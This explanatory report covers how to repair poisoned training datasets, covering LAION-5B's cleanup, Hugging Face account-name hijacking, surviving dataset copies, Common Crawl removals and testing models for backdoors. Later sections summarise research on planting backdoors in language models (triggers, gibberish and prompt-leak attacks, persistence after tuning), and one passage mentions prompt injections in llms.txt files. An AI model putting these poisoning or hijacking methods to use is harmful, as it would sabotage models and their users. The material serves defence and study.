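The agencies recommend that maintainers digitally sign the original data and that whoever later changes it sign the new revision. A signature shows who issued a file, so signed revisions would let users tell a genuine repair from a second attack. A hash alone can't do this, because an intruder who replaces a file on a host can also replace the hash published beside it. The intruder can't sign the new file without the maintainer's secret key.

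Other parts of the agencies' advice are harder to put into practice. The agencies tell downloaders to discard every mismatch, but don't mention that on CC3M this meant losing most of the images still online. They also want maintainers to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains nothing malicious when it is published. Current filters miss well-disguised poison, so such a certificate is mostly evidence that someone checked the dataset.

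The NSA and its partners wrote their guidance primarily for organisations that use AI systems, such as defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. A defence contractor can refuse a dataset that has no certificate, but a volunteer with a list of five billion web addresses can't easily download several hundred terabytes again every few months. The guidance is also mainly about prevention, and gives maintainers no procedure for withdrawing a dataset or telling its users during an incident.

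### How LAION repaired LAION-5B

LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, has published an unusually full account of how it withdrew and repaired the dataset. LAION-5B contained unlawful content, though nobody has suggested that it was planted to influence a model. LAION still faced much the same task as the maintainer of a poisoned index dataset, since it had to find a few thousand bad entries among billions and remove them without revealing where they were.

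*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. The researchers used perceptual and cryptographic hashes of known images, looked for pictures similar to those already identified, and ran automatic classifiers. They didn't view the abuse images, but reported their web addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) confirmed matches where possible (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

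The study found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Stanford's library record dates the report to 20 December 2023. In a notice dated the day before, LAION (2023) said it was temporarily taking down its datasets to make sure they were safe before republishing them. LAION-400M also went offline.

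LAION (2024) later complained that it had heard about the study from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. Coordinated disclosure usually gives much more notice, and LAION would probably have taken the list offline sooner if it had received an earlier private warning. However, 404 Media reported that as early as 2021, LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that their datasets contained such material.

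LAION says it took down every accessible copy and derivative it knew of, and urged users to delete the dataset or clean it themselves. Stanford's researchers similarly wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or "work with intermediaries to clean the material", as quoted in PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*.

To repair the list, LAION needed to identify the images without opening them. It already had hashes of LAION-5B's images, which it had computed in March 2023 as a defence against poisoning after a warning from Carlini's team. It compared these hashes with lists from C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, and Thiel.

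| Date in 2024 | Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | IWF | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | IWF, longer list | 2.2 million | 18, including the earlier 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The final counts for each source add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the total as 2,236 links, presumably because some links matched more than one list. Thiel's short list produced more matches than the other organisations' 16 million hashes combined, probably because it came from a search of this dataset. Someone repairing a poisoned dataset would likewise probably find more bad files using the records of whoever discovered the poisoning than using a general list.

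LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images, and notes that many of those links are probably dead. But the bound holds only for exact copies of images that child-protection organisations had already catalogued. LAION matched exact hashes, so it would have missed resized copies of known images and any image not yet catalogued.

Besides those links, LAION removed about 65 million entries that a classifier had scored above 0.95 for unsafe content and in which text filters had found suspicious keywords. A stricter version drops about 176 million entries to remove most sexual content. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to photos with private information about children, and LAION removed every matching entry even though it could confirm only some of the reports. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 362 Australian children and 358 Brazilian children in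 the images it found.

Removing millions of extra entries also gave other people a safe way to clean their copies. Someone with an old copy of LAION-5B, or a dataset made from it, can delete any entries that are no longer in the new list. Comparing the two lists doesn't reveal the abuse links, because about 29,000 other entries were removed for each abuse link. This method would work less well for poisoned data, because someone could find the poisoned entries fairly quickly if they were all on one domain or shared a visible trigger.

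LAION released the corrected list, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, 255 days after the withdrawal. The first large hash list had arrived two months after the withdrawal, and the matching was complete by late April. Preparing the release took another four months. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements.

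During those eight months, researchers had no official copy of a dataset that many published studies depended on. Its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, contains only material from the original, so results should be similar, but researchers can't use it to repeat old experiments exactly. LAION argues that the removals are too small to matter much in a dataset this large, which is plausible for most research.

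Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167 entries, roughly 320 million fewer than the 5.85 billion that LAION gave for its datasets in December 2023. The removals that LAION describes account for only 65 million or 176 million of these, depending on the version. The rest may have a simple explanation, such as dead links, but LAION didn't give one in its announcement. A list of how many entries it removed for each reason would have explained the difference.

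Users must give their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading either version from Hugging Face. This inconveniences researchers, but it should make them easier to reach if LAION finds another fault.

### Names and notices after withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset can give an attacker a new opportunity if the maintainer also closes the account. Hugging Face identifies models and datasets by an account name followed by a project name, and many scripts download whatever is at that address.

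Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and put a new model at the old address. The researchers registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms still listed, then uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own servers, and both platforms ran it. The team also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names an attacker could claim. Google now checks daily for such models, but Unit 42 says the wider risk remains.

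The danger is harder to notice when a maintainer moves a project to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's files take priority over the redirect.

Unit 42 tested only models, but there is fairly good indirect evidence that dataset names can be reused too. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported an earlier warning from Legit Security, a software security company, that covered both models and datasets. Hugging Face replied that it automatically retires the old names of the most popular models and datasets when developers rename them. It would have little reason to do this for datasets if their names could not be reused.

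That protection has missed at least one popular name. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face AIJacking Attack* describes an old account name whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face blocked the name manually after Legit Security reported it. Hugging Face may have improved the protection since, but the maintainer of an obscure dataset shouldn't rely on it.

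Reuse of a withdrawn dataset's name would be especially misleading if the dataset had been poisoned. Scripts that download the dataset would stop working when the maintainer withdrew it. If an attacker then took the name, the scripts would work again but download the attacker's files, and users would assume that the maintainer had fixed the problem.

The maintainer can prevent this by keeping the account and the project page and removing only the files. A maintainer who has to close the account should first ask the host to block reuse of the name. Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific revision, as Unit 42 recommends for models, because the request will fail if a stranger has replaced the project. But a script that requests the poisoned revision will never download the corrected one, so its owner still needs to check for notices.

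Some datasets have a DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers cite in papers. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Request to delete DOI-locked dataset*, a user couldn't delete such a dataset through the website, and another user replied that Hugging Face's staff would probably have to do it. The thread isn't official policy. The obstacle is useful if it makes a maintainer write a notice before deleting the dataset, because readers will follow the DOI for years.

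The notice at the old address should tell people what to do with the copy they have. For Garden Birds, it could read: "Versions 1.0 to 1.2 point to 412 altered pictures. If you downloaded the pictures after 14 February 2026, check them against the attached hashes. Use version 1.3 instead." The notice should also include a link to the registry entry and a contact address. LAION's notice of December 2023 gave no method for checking a copy, and LAION provided one only with the reissue eight months later.

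Most downloads run from scripts, so few people will see a notice on the dataset's page if the download still works. If the maintainer removes the poisoned files, the scripts fail and someone goes to the page to find out why.

### Testing whether a repair is complete

The maintainer's part of the repair is complete when anyone who follows the old instructions either gets good data or learns why the data is gone. Someone other than the maintainer should test this on a computer that has never held the dataset.

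- Follow the original download instructions with the most popular tool's default settings, then search the result for the hashes of the known bad records. None should turn up.
- Request every earlier version, by number and by revision. Each request should fail or lead to the notice.
- For an index dataset, include one harmless entry whose picture deliberately doesn't match its hash. If the picture arrives anyway, the tool isn't checking hashes.
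- For a snapshot, take the next release and count the edits that volunteers reverted within a day of copying. If the publisher has introduced a one-day delay, there should be almost none.
- Compare the old data with the new and find a stated reason for every difference.
- Try to clean an old copy using only what the maintainer has published.
- Look up who controls the old account name, and check that the old address and any DOI lead to the notice.

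Garden Birds 1.3 would pass the search for known bad records. If the maintainer had deleted the affected domain but published no hashes, the release would fail the test with the mismatched picture, and anyone who bought a lapsed domain on the list could repeat the attack.

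## Copies, derived datasets and new crawls

Suppose the maintainer of Garden Birds, the invented list of bird photographs, releases a corrected version that passes every test. A university still has the old list on its server, a smaller dataset called Raptors still includes 190 of the altered entries, and the next crawler can still collect the sparrow pictures from the web.

The university's copy is a mirror, an unchanged copy kept by someone other than the maintainer. It has the same hash as the maintainer's old file, so it is easy to recognise once found. Raptors is a derived dataset, made by filtering, merging, translating or sampling another dataset. Its records may have lost the identifiers linking them to Garden Birds. A recrawl is a fresh collection of web pages, which can pick up the poison again as long as the source is online.

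### What happened to withdrawn face datasets

The best counts of surviving copies come from face recognition research. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines how researchers used three datasets of faces and people. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs) and DukeMTMC (video of people on Duke University's campus) had withdrawn them in April 2019 after criticism over privacy. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was still available. None of this data was poisoned, but withdrawing it raised the same problem of surviving copies.

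The team listed all the derivatives it could find, including models trained on the data. It then collected the papers that cited a dataset or one of its derivatives, about 1,400 for each of the withdrawn datasets. The first author read a fifth of those, plus 400 papers on Labeled Faces in the Wild, for a total of 946, and noted which ones had used the data.

| After the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
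|---|---|---|
| Original files | Still on two public sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on the data | 20 | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up from a one-fifth sample gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020 alone. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list and because papers reveal little about what companies do. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they had found at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after its removal.

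DukeMTMC is the more worrying case. The withdrawal had worked about as well as a withdrawal can, since the team couldn't find the original anywhere, but researchers still used the data more often than MS-Celeb-1M, mostly through derivatives. The best known, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of images of people cropped from the video frames, so a hash of the original video wouldn't match any of them.

Neither dataset's website had a notice telling people to stop using the data. The MS-Celeb-1M site had only filler text, and the DukeMTMC address returned an error. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not through an official channel. A clear notice might work somewhat better for poisoned data, because people have a selfish reason to drop data that could sabotage their own model, whereas the face datasets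 harmed other people.

Derivatives can also omit the original dataset's notices. Microsoft licensed MS-Celeb-1M only for non-commercial research, but of the 21 repositories Peng and colleagues found with models trained on it, just three repeated that restriction. Five of the derivatives were "cleaned" versions, meaning that somebody had tidied up noisy data. A user looking for a safe copy could easily mistake this cleaning for a security check.

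A later recheck is weak evidence that use of MS-Celeb-1M has declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, a 2023 paper, found only four GitHub projects using the dataset in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. The later count came from a search for the dataset's name, while Peng's team had looked for six types of model that people commonly train on it. The name search would miss any project that uses the data without naming it.

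### Finding relatives on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a dataset's sources on its page but doesn't require it, so someone can download a dataset, filter it and upload the result without naming the original. Searching for the original's name therefore finds only the derived datasets whose uploaders mentioned it.

To find the others, an investigator has to search the contents. This can work for an exact string, as when Truffle Security scanned the platform and found one leaked key in about 18 copies of the same conversation. The scan doesn't show which copy came first or who took it from whom. The order matters less for a repair, because every holder needs the warning, but an investigator who knows it can ask each maker what they changed.

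Large sources may also have more than one official copy. Common Crawl put its April 2026 archive on Hugging Face as an experiment and kept the usual copy on Amazon's storage service. Anyone who asks for a page's removal should ask about both copies.

### One page in three corpora

Suppose a stranger inserted a poisoned paragraph into a page on a gardening website in April 2019. Common Crawl's crawler visits that month and stores the page in WARC, a standard format for archiving web pages as the server sent them. The record includes its own identifier, the page's address and the time of capture. Common Crawl also publishes a plain-text version of the page.

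Google built C4, a corpus for training language models, from the plain text of that single crawl. Its filters kept only lines that ended in punctuation, dropped very short pages, and removed runs of three sentences that had appeared elsewhere. If the gardening page passes these filters, it loses its menu and headings and perhaps a few sentences. The widely used public edition of C4 keeps the page's address and a timestamp with the text, but not Common Crawl's identifier.

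Hugging Face built FineWeb from many crawls from 2013 onwards. It used different software to extract the text from the WARC files, filtered pages by address, language and quality, removed near-duplicates and masked email addresses. Each record keeps the page's address, the name of the crawl and Common Crawl's identifier.

The planted paragraph may be identical in all three versions of the page, but the text around it differs, so the versions have different hashes. They still share a URL. If somebody translates the FineWeb version into Spanish and uploads only the text, searching for the URL or the English wording won't find the translation.

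Makers of derived datasets can avoid most of these problems by storing the original web address, capture date and record identifier with each text. These fields take up very little space compared with the text. A maintainer who doesn't read Spanish could then use them to find and remove a bad page from a Spanish translation.

### What near-duplicate search can recover

If the identifiers are gone, an investigator can search for similar wording. A common method splits each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either.

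Comparing every pair among billions of documents is impractical, so programs use MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers. Similar documents tend to have many of these numbers in common. FineWeb's deduplication used 112 numbers per document, in 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. Two documents with similarity s have a 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴ chance of being treated as duplicates.

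The table applies this formula to a document of 204 words, which has 200 runs if none repeats.

| Change to the document | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 0.95 | Nearly 100% |
| Ten words replaced, spread through the text | 0.60 | 21% |
| Second half deleted | 0.49 | 5% |
| Translated | About 0 | About 0% |

Replacing a single word changes five runs, so ten scattered replacements hide most copies. These settings make sense for tidying a corpus, where a missed duplicate does little harm, but they are too strict for finding poisoned data.

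An investigator should measure what share of the planted paragraph's runs of text appears in each document. If the paragraph is unchanged, the share is 100%, regardless of the page's length or how a filter altered the rest of it. Searching for the whole page would miss many of these copies.

Translations are harder to find. Some language models give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so an investigator can compare embeddings to pick out candidates for a person to read. It is quicker to search first for anything a translator would probably leave unchanged, such as a product name, a web address or a nonsense trigger phrase.

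### Removing a page from an old crawl

On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner that accused Common Crawl of supplying AI companies with paywalled news articles, as PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* recounts. Reisner also looked into what happened when publishers asked Common Crawl to remove their articles.

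Common Crawl had agreed to remove The New York Times's articles and had confirmed a similar request from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Reisner, writing in The Atlantic, found material from both still available. Reisner also reported that none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016.

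Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied that the organisation had lied to publishers, but confirmed that it doesn't edit WARC files after publication because doing so would break their integrity. Instead, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. He added that a "no captures" search result reflects how Common Crawl generates its indices, not what it has stored.

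That is hard to reconcile with the December 2024 letter in which Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about half of one organisation's content was gone. The lawyer may have meant that it was gone from the search tools. Because an empty search result doesn't show whether a page is still in the archive, it helps for someone reporting poison to record the name of the WARC file and the record's position in it when they first find the page. They can then download that part of the file again later and check whether the page is still there.

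Common Crawl compresses each record separately, so it could delete a poisoned page by issuing a replacement file without it. The new file would have a different hash, and Common Crawl would have to update its index and tell users why the file had changed. Removing every article from hundreds of newspapers this way would be a huge job, but removing a few hundred poisoned pages would be much less work.

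Common Crawl's terms also let it remove any crawled content at any time, as the News Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, points out in its letter *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026). The association says that some members sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier, without success. In June 2026, a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter claiming that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with a request and later said that the cost of the technical work prevented it from doing so. Skrenta declined to comment on that letter when Tobitt asked. Both associations want publishers paid for AI training, so their accusations come from one side of a commercial dispute.

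The policy Skrenta described is therefore to hide old pages and leave them out of later crawls, but not to delete them. He was answering copyright complaints, and Common Crawl might make an exception for poison, since deleting it would protect the archive's users. A finder should ask for deletion but plan on the old files staying as they are.

### Reverted edits in old Wikipedia dumps

Reverting a bad edit doesn't change the dumps that already contain it, so people can go on training on the malicious text, as Carlini and colleagues point out. The next dump will normally have the corrected article, but many people keep using an old one.

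One popular Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face is a processed copy of the 1 November 2023 dump, so it likely contains any vandalism that was in that dump.

The easiest way to check for reverted edits is to use the revision number that the original dump lists for each article. The processed copy keeps each article's title, address and text but omits that number, so its users have to go back to the original dump or compare the text with the article's history.

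### Counting the copies

Cleaning only the latest crawl achieves little if earlier crawls also captured the poisoned page. A crawl can miss a page because it takes only a sample of most websites, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Suppose a poisoned page stays online for eight monthly crawls, and each has a one-in-two chance of capturing it. The expected number of captures is 8 × ½ = 4, and cleaning the latest crawl removes at most one of them.

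Suppose also that people make five derived datasets from each crawl, and that all five include the page whenever the crawl has it. That adds 4 × 5 = 20 copies, for a total of 24.

| What somebody cleans | Expected copies left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| The newest crawl | 23.5 |
| The newest crawl and the five datasets made from it | 21 |
| All eight crawls, but no derived datasets | 20 |
| All the derived datasets, but no crawls | 4 |

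The newest crawl holds an average of half a copy out of the total of 24, so cleaning it removes about 2% of them. Cleaning it before anyone makes datasets from it would avoid three copies instead of half of one. Taking the page offline removes none of the 24 existing copies, but it prevents an average of three new ones each month.

The numbers are invented, and the second assumption is probably too pessimistic for most pages. In the comment simulation by Graf and colleagues, only 5.5% of pages passed the filters for Dolma 3. If every derived dataset were that strict, only about one of the 20 derived copies would remain. But the example leaves out mirrors and any datasets built from the derived ones.

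A dataset that combines several crawls can contain the same page more than once. FineWeb's developers, for example, removed near-duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because they found that this produced better models.

Searching the old crawls for a page is feasible if its address is known. The eight archives that Common Crawl released from March to October 2026 hold about 17 billion pages in total, but an index lists them by address, so a search doesn't have to read them all. The search is a much bigger job if only a passage of the page's text is known.

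### Poison that stays online

The Pravda network of pro-Russian websites is a problem for every new crawl because it keeps publishing. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

How much of this reaches AI models is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found that chatbots repeated them in only 5% of answers, mostly on subjects with little reliable coverage. The two teams asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap.

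Like the Atlantic Council's findings, neither result shows that the articles were in anyone's training data, because chatbots can also repeat pages they find through search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, since a day is very little time to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. If so, cleaning a dataset wouldn't have helped.

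Anyone with a list of the network's domains can measure its presence in training data directly by counting its pages in Common Crawl's index and FineWeb's records, which both include page addresses. The FineWeb count would be more useful because filtering removes many crawled pages. Such published counts are much harder to find than tests of chatbots, and even a large count wouldn't show what a model had learned.

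Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files from its July 2026 archive. Website owners write these files for language models to read. A few of the files contained prompt injections, which are hidden or misleading instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them. Whoever wrote them was probably targeting models that browse the web, but the text is now in the archive as well.

Some people want crawlers to collect bad data as a protest. Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to link to pages of deliberately wrong or harmful material. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) says that people who work on AI started the campaign to weaken models and draw attention to how vulnerable they are. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which repeats a report from The Register, says that a paper Anthropic published in October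 2025 inspired the organisers. It also says that the source for the story works at a major US technology company.

The paper is presumably the one by Souly and colleagues, and it doesn't support the campaign's larger claim. Making a model worse at everything would probably take far more material than teaching it to produce gibberish after one trigger, and that material would have to get past filters designed to remove junk. Neither report gives a count of the campaign's pages in any dataset or a measurement of a damaged model. Maintainers should treat the campaign as a real attempt with an unknown effect.

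Other website owners mainly want to deter scrapers. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that feeds scrapers generated nonsense, in the hope of making scraping too expensive to be worthwhile. A crawler operator can probably avoid much of this nonsense by respecting robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states which crawlers may visit, but that won't help against an attacker who wants to be crawled.

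### Blocklists, removal lists and filters

The easiest way to exclude a known source is with a domain blocklist, a set of domains that a crawler or dataset builder skips entirely. It works well for websites that publish nothing else of value, and the Pravda network is a good candidate. But the network can register new domains, and other websites can copy its articles.

Publishers have a similar problem with copyright. Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* describes a lawsuit filed in July 2026 that alleges Common Crawl picked up copies of books from pirate sites and subscription libraries. The publishers couldn't have prevented this with robots.txt files on their own websites. No court has ruled on the claims.

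Blocking a domain can also do more damage than the poison. If a stranger plants comments under 20 articles on a newspaper's website that has 100,000 pages, blocking the domain removes 99,980 good pages as well. Someone could plant the comments deliberately to keep the newspaper out of future training data. Domains also change owners, so each blocklist entry should have a review date.

A shared removal list is more precise because it can include individual pages, along with the dates of the bad captures and the hashes from a registry entry. Common Crawl (2025) set up something similar for publishers' legal opt-outs, explaining that many users of its data didn't know about the requests. It has since marked that announcement as obsolete, but Tobitt reported in June 2026 that Common Crawl still published a registry, in which one association's entry covered more than 900 news websites.

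Common Crawl argued in a submission to a UK government consultation that whoever trains on the data should apply opt-outs, rather than the organisation that archives it. Publishers have reason to dislike this because it leaves their articles in the archive. One advantage for handling poisoned data is that a developer can apply a current list of poisoned pages to a crawl from 2019 without waiting for anyone to edit the files.

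A removal list only works if developers know about it. News Media Alliance complains that Common Crawl's opt-out registry is one of 27 links at the bottom of the home page and has no instruction not to use the listed content. A removal list for poisoned data should be a file that download tools fetch and apply by default, and the tools should report what they left out.

People will also try to get legitimate pages onto such a list. In March 2026, Google removed a Press Gazette investigation from its search results after somebody falsely claimed that it copied an article in The Verge. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, reports that the investigation was back in the results by 31 March, six days after publication. Press Gazette could read the complaint because Google linked to it in a public database.

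Whoever runs a removal list for poisoned pages should require evidence for each entry, have a second person check it, publish the reason for the removal and let the website owner appeal. Wrongly removing a page is harder to undo in a dataset than in a search engine, because every model trained on that version of the dataset was trained without the page.

Filters that run on every crawl can catch a known poisoned passage when it appears on a new domain. Such narrow filters rarely flag legitimate pages, apart from news reports and research papers that quote the passage. Broader filters for low-quality text flag many more legitimate pages and, as the earlier tests showed, can still miss well-written poison. Whoever adds a new passage to a filter also needs to run the updated filter on old crawls, or a developer who combines crawls from March and October will still get the poison from March.

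A developer can combine all of these when assembling a training set. In the copy-count example, a removal list with the page's address would keep out all four captures even if Common Crawl never changed a file. It would also catch copies in derived datasets that kept the address. The developer would have to search for the planted passage to find copies stored without the address.

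## What to do about models already trained on the data

Cleaning a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly for each batch of examples, and the finished model consists of those parameters, with no link to the records. The maintainer of Garden Birds, the invented bird dataset, can delete all 412 sparrow pictures, but an app trained on them may still label any bird with a yellow square as a hawk.

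The developer of a model trained on a poisoned dataset has to find out whether the poisoned examples were among those used in training, whether they affected the model, and which repair is worth paying for. It makes sense to answer these questions in order, because the early checks are cheap and retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

### Whether the poison reached the model

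The developer first checks the bill of materials for the affected version, the download date and any derived datasets. Many developers never handled the original data because they fine-tuned someone else's model. They have to ask that model's developer whether its training data included the affected version, and should treat their own model as exposed until they get an answer.

The next step is to look for the poisoned records in the files that the training program read, because filtering or sampling may have removed some of them. If sampling left 25 poisoned documents, a filter as strict as the one in Graf and colleagues' comment simulation would leave one or two. Developers often repeat their best sources several times during training, so they should also note how many times each surviving record appeared.

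If a thorough search finds no poisoned data, the developer can record the result and stop. If the training files no longer exist, the developer can only test the model.

The poisoning may also carry over to models that people make by fine-tuning the poisoned model, merging it with other models, or training new models on its answers. Searching those answers for the trigger isn't enough to clear a model trained on them, since models can pick up traits from text that never mentions those traits.

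### Testing for a hidden trigger

If the report names a suspected trigger, the developer can give the model a few hundred ordinary prompts with and without the trigger. The developer should also run the same prompts on a comparable model that was not trained on the data, because a strange string can disrupt a clean model's output too. Some backdoors work only occasionally. If one works on 1% of attempts, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

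Tests for backdoors should cover the finished model. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor rarely worked in the raw model, which hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. Fine-tuning on clean conversations taught the model this format, and the backdoor appeared. Anyone who tested only the raw model would probably have missed the backdoor.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can mostly only guess at it. If it is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, so a benchmark, which might have 10,000 questions, is unlikely to include the right one. Benchmark scores don't reveal the backdoor either, because the clean training examples still teach the model to behave normally without the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with four billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned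 one.

The most effective trigger tested was a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear naturally on the computers of people who work with Anthropic, so the attacker wouldn't have to insert anything after the model's release. Because the path looks ordinary, a filter that checks a model's input for strange strings wouldn't stop it.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

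Standard tests can miss poisoning even when it has no trigger. Alber and colleagues, at the New York hospital system NYU Langone and elsewhere, showed this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025.

The team worked with a copy of The Pile, a popular collection of training text. In one experiment, they replaced 0.001% of the training text (one million of 100 billion tokens) with vaccine misinformation. A language model wrote the 2,000 articles they needed for about $5. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on the result, and clinicians compared its output with a clean model's without knowing which was which. Harmful content rose by 4.8% compared with the clean model.

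That is a modest rise for a very small amount of poisoned data. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government agency's summary of the study, warns that poisoned models could compromise patient safety. But the study measured what the models wrote, and no patient or doctor acted on it.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. These benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice exam questions, few of which touch on any particular false claim. A model can answer them correctly and still give bad advice when someone asks an open question about vaccines.

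Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Software extracts the medical claims from an answer and flags any that it can't match to the graph. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Those figures imply that about one in five flags was a false alarm.

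*Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade article about the study, describes this approach as valuable because it verifies the output independently. It also has the advantage of working even when the poison is unknown. But the model remains poisoned, and the graph needs updating as medicine changes. The method also requires a good catalogue of accepted facts on the subject, so it wouldn't help much with a model poisoned to prefer one brand of printer.

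### Whether later training removes the poison

Most language models go through instruction tuning and other later training before release, which might remove the poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to seven billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was poison from the start. They then applied instruction tuning and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

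Three of the four attacks survived:

- When the trigger appeared, models poisoned to produce gibberish did so in up to 100% of answers. This attack still worked with only 0.001% poison.
- Models poisoned to repeat confidential instructions leaked more of them than clean models did under a handwritten attack, at least above one billion parameters.
- Models poisoned to prefer certain products or believe false facts kept a consistent bias. This attack needed no trigger.
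- Models poisoned to comply with harmful requests were no less safe than clean ones after the later training, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data requires an attacker to place a lot of text. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could do this through Wikipedia alone, which made up 4.3% of the data for the OLMo models they were imitating. That looks less plausible for the newer Dolma 3 corpus, where Wikipedia's share is far smaller. The gibberish attack is more worrying because it needs only a hundredth as much poisoned text.

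Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. The strongest backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents survived instruction tuning, preference training and practice on command-line tasks. Its success rate, again counting a success if any of 32 tries worked, was 92.0% after instruction tuning and hardly changed after the other two stages. With a trigger made of rare punctuation marks, the rates after the three stages were only 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

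Graf and colleagues saw much more of the effect disappear. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the attacker's brand 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, the difference was 7.4 points, so about 40% of the effect remained, far more than in their largest models. With a hundredth as much poison, 1.8 of 3.0 points remained in the smallest model, or 60%, so the weaker effect didn't shrink by a larger share.

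Preference training also has mixed results against backdoors planted during fine-tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that preference training on clean data deactivated such a backdoor in models of three sizes. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that an attack on models that write out their reasoning still succeeded more than half the time after preference training, and that the model also got worse at legitimate reasoning. The researchers tested only one small model because they lacked the computing power for more.

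Part of the difference may be whether the clean data contains the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes speech models with backdoors that respond to a particular person's voice. In one model, further training on clean recordings cut the attack's success rate to 2.3% or less, even when those recordings didn't include the person's voice. In a second model, the backdoor for one target speaker went away only when the clean recordings included her voice.

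Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues provide better evidence for this explanation in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026). They planted backdoors in language models, then trained the models on ordinary text without the triggers, which left the backdoors in place. When they instead inserted one backdoor's trigger into 1% of the passages and kept the normal text after it, the model learned to ignore that trigger in 20 training steps, or about 20,000 passages, some 200 of which contained the trigger.

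A developer who knows the trigger can therefore try a repair that takes fairly few resources. It's worth testing variations of the trigger afterwards, such as different capitalization or positions in the prompt, in case the model has learned to ignore only the exact version used in the repair.

The research was mainly about unknown triggers. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, teaching the model to ignore a trigger for German also disabled one for French. In Gaperon, whose French and German backdoors date from its original training, removing either one also removed the other. But backdoors that made a model output a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

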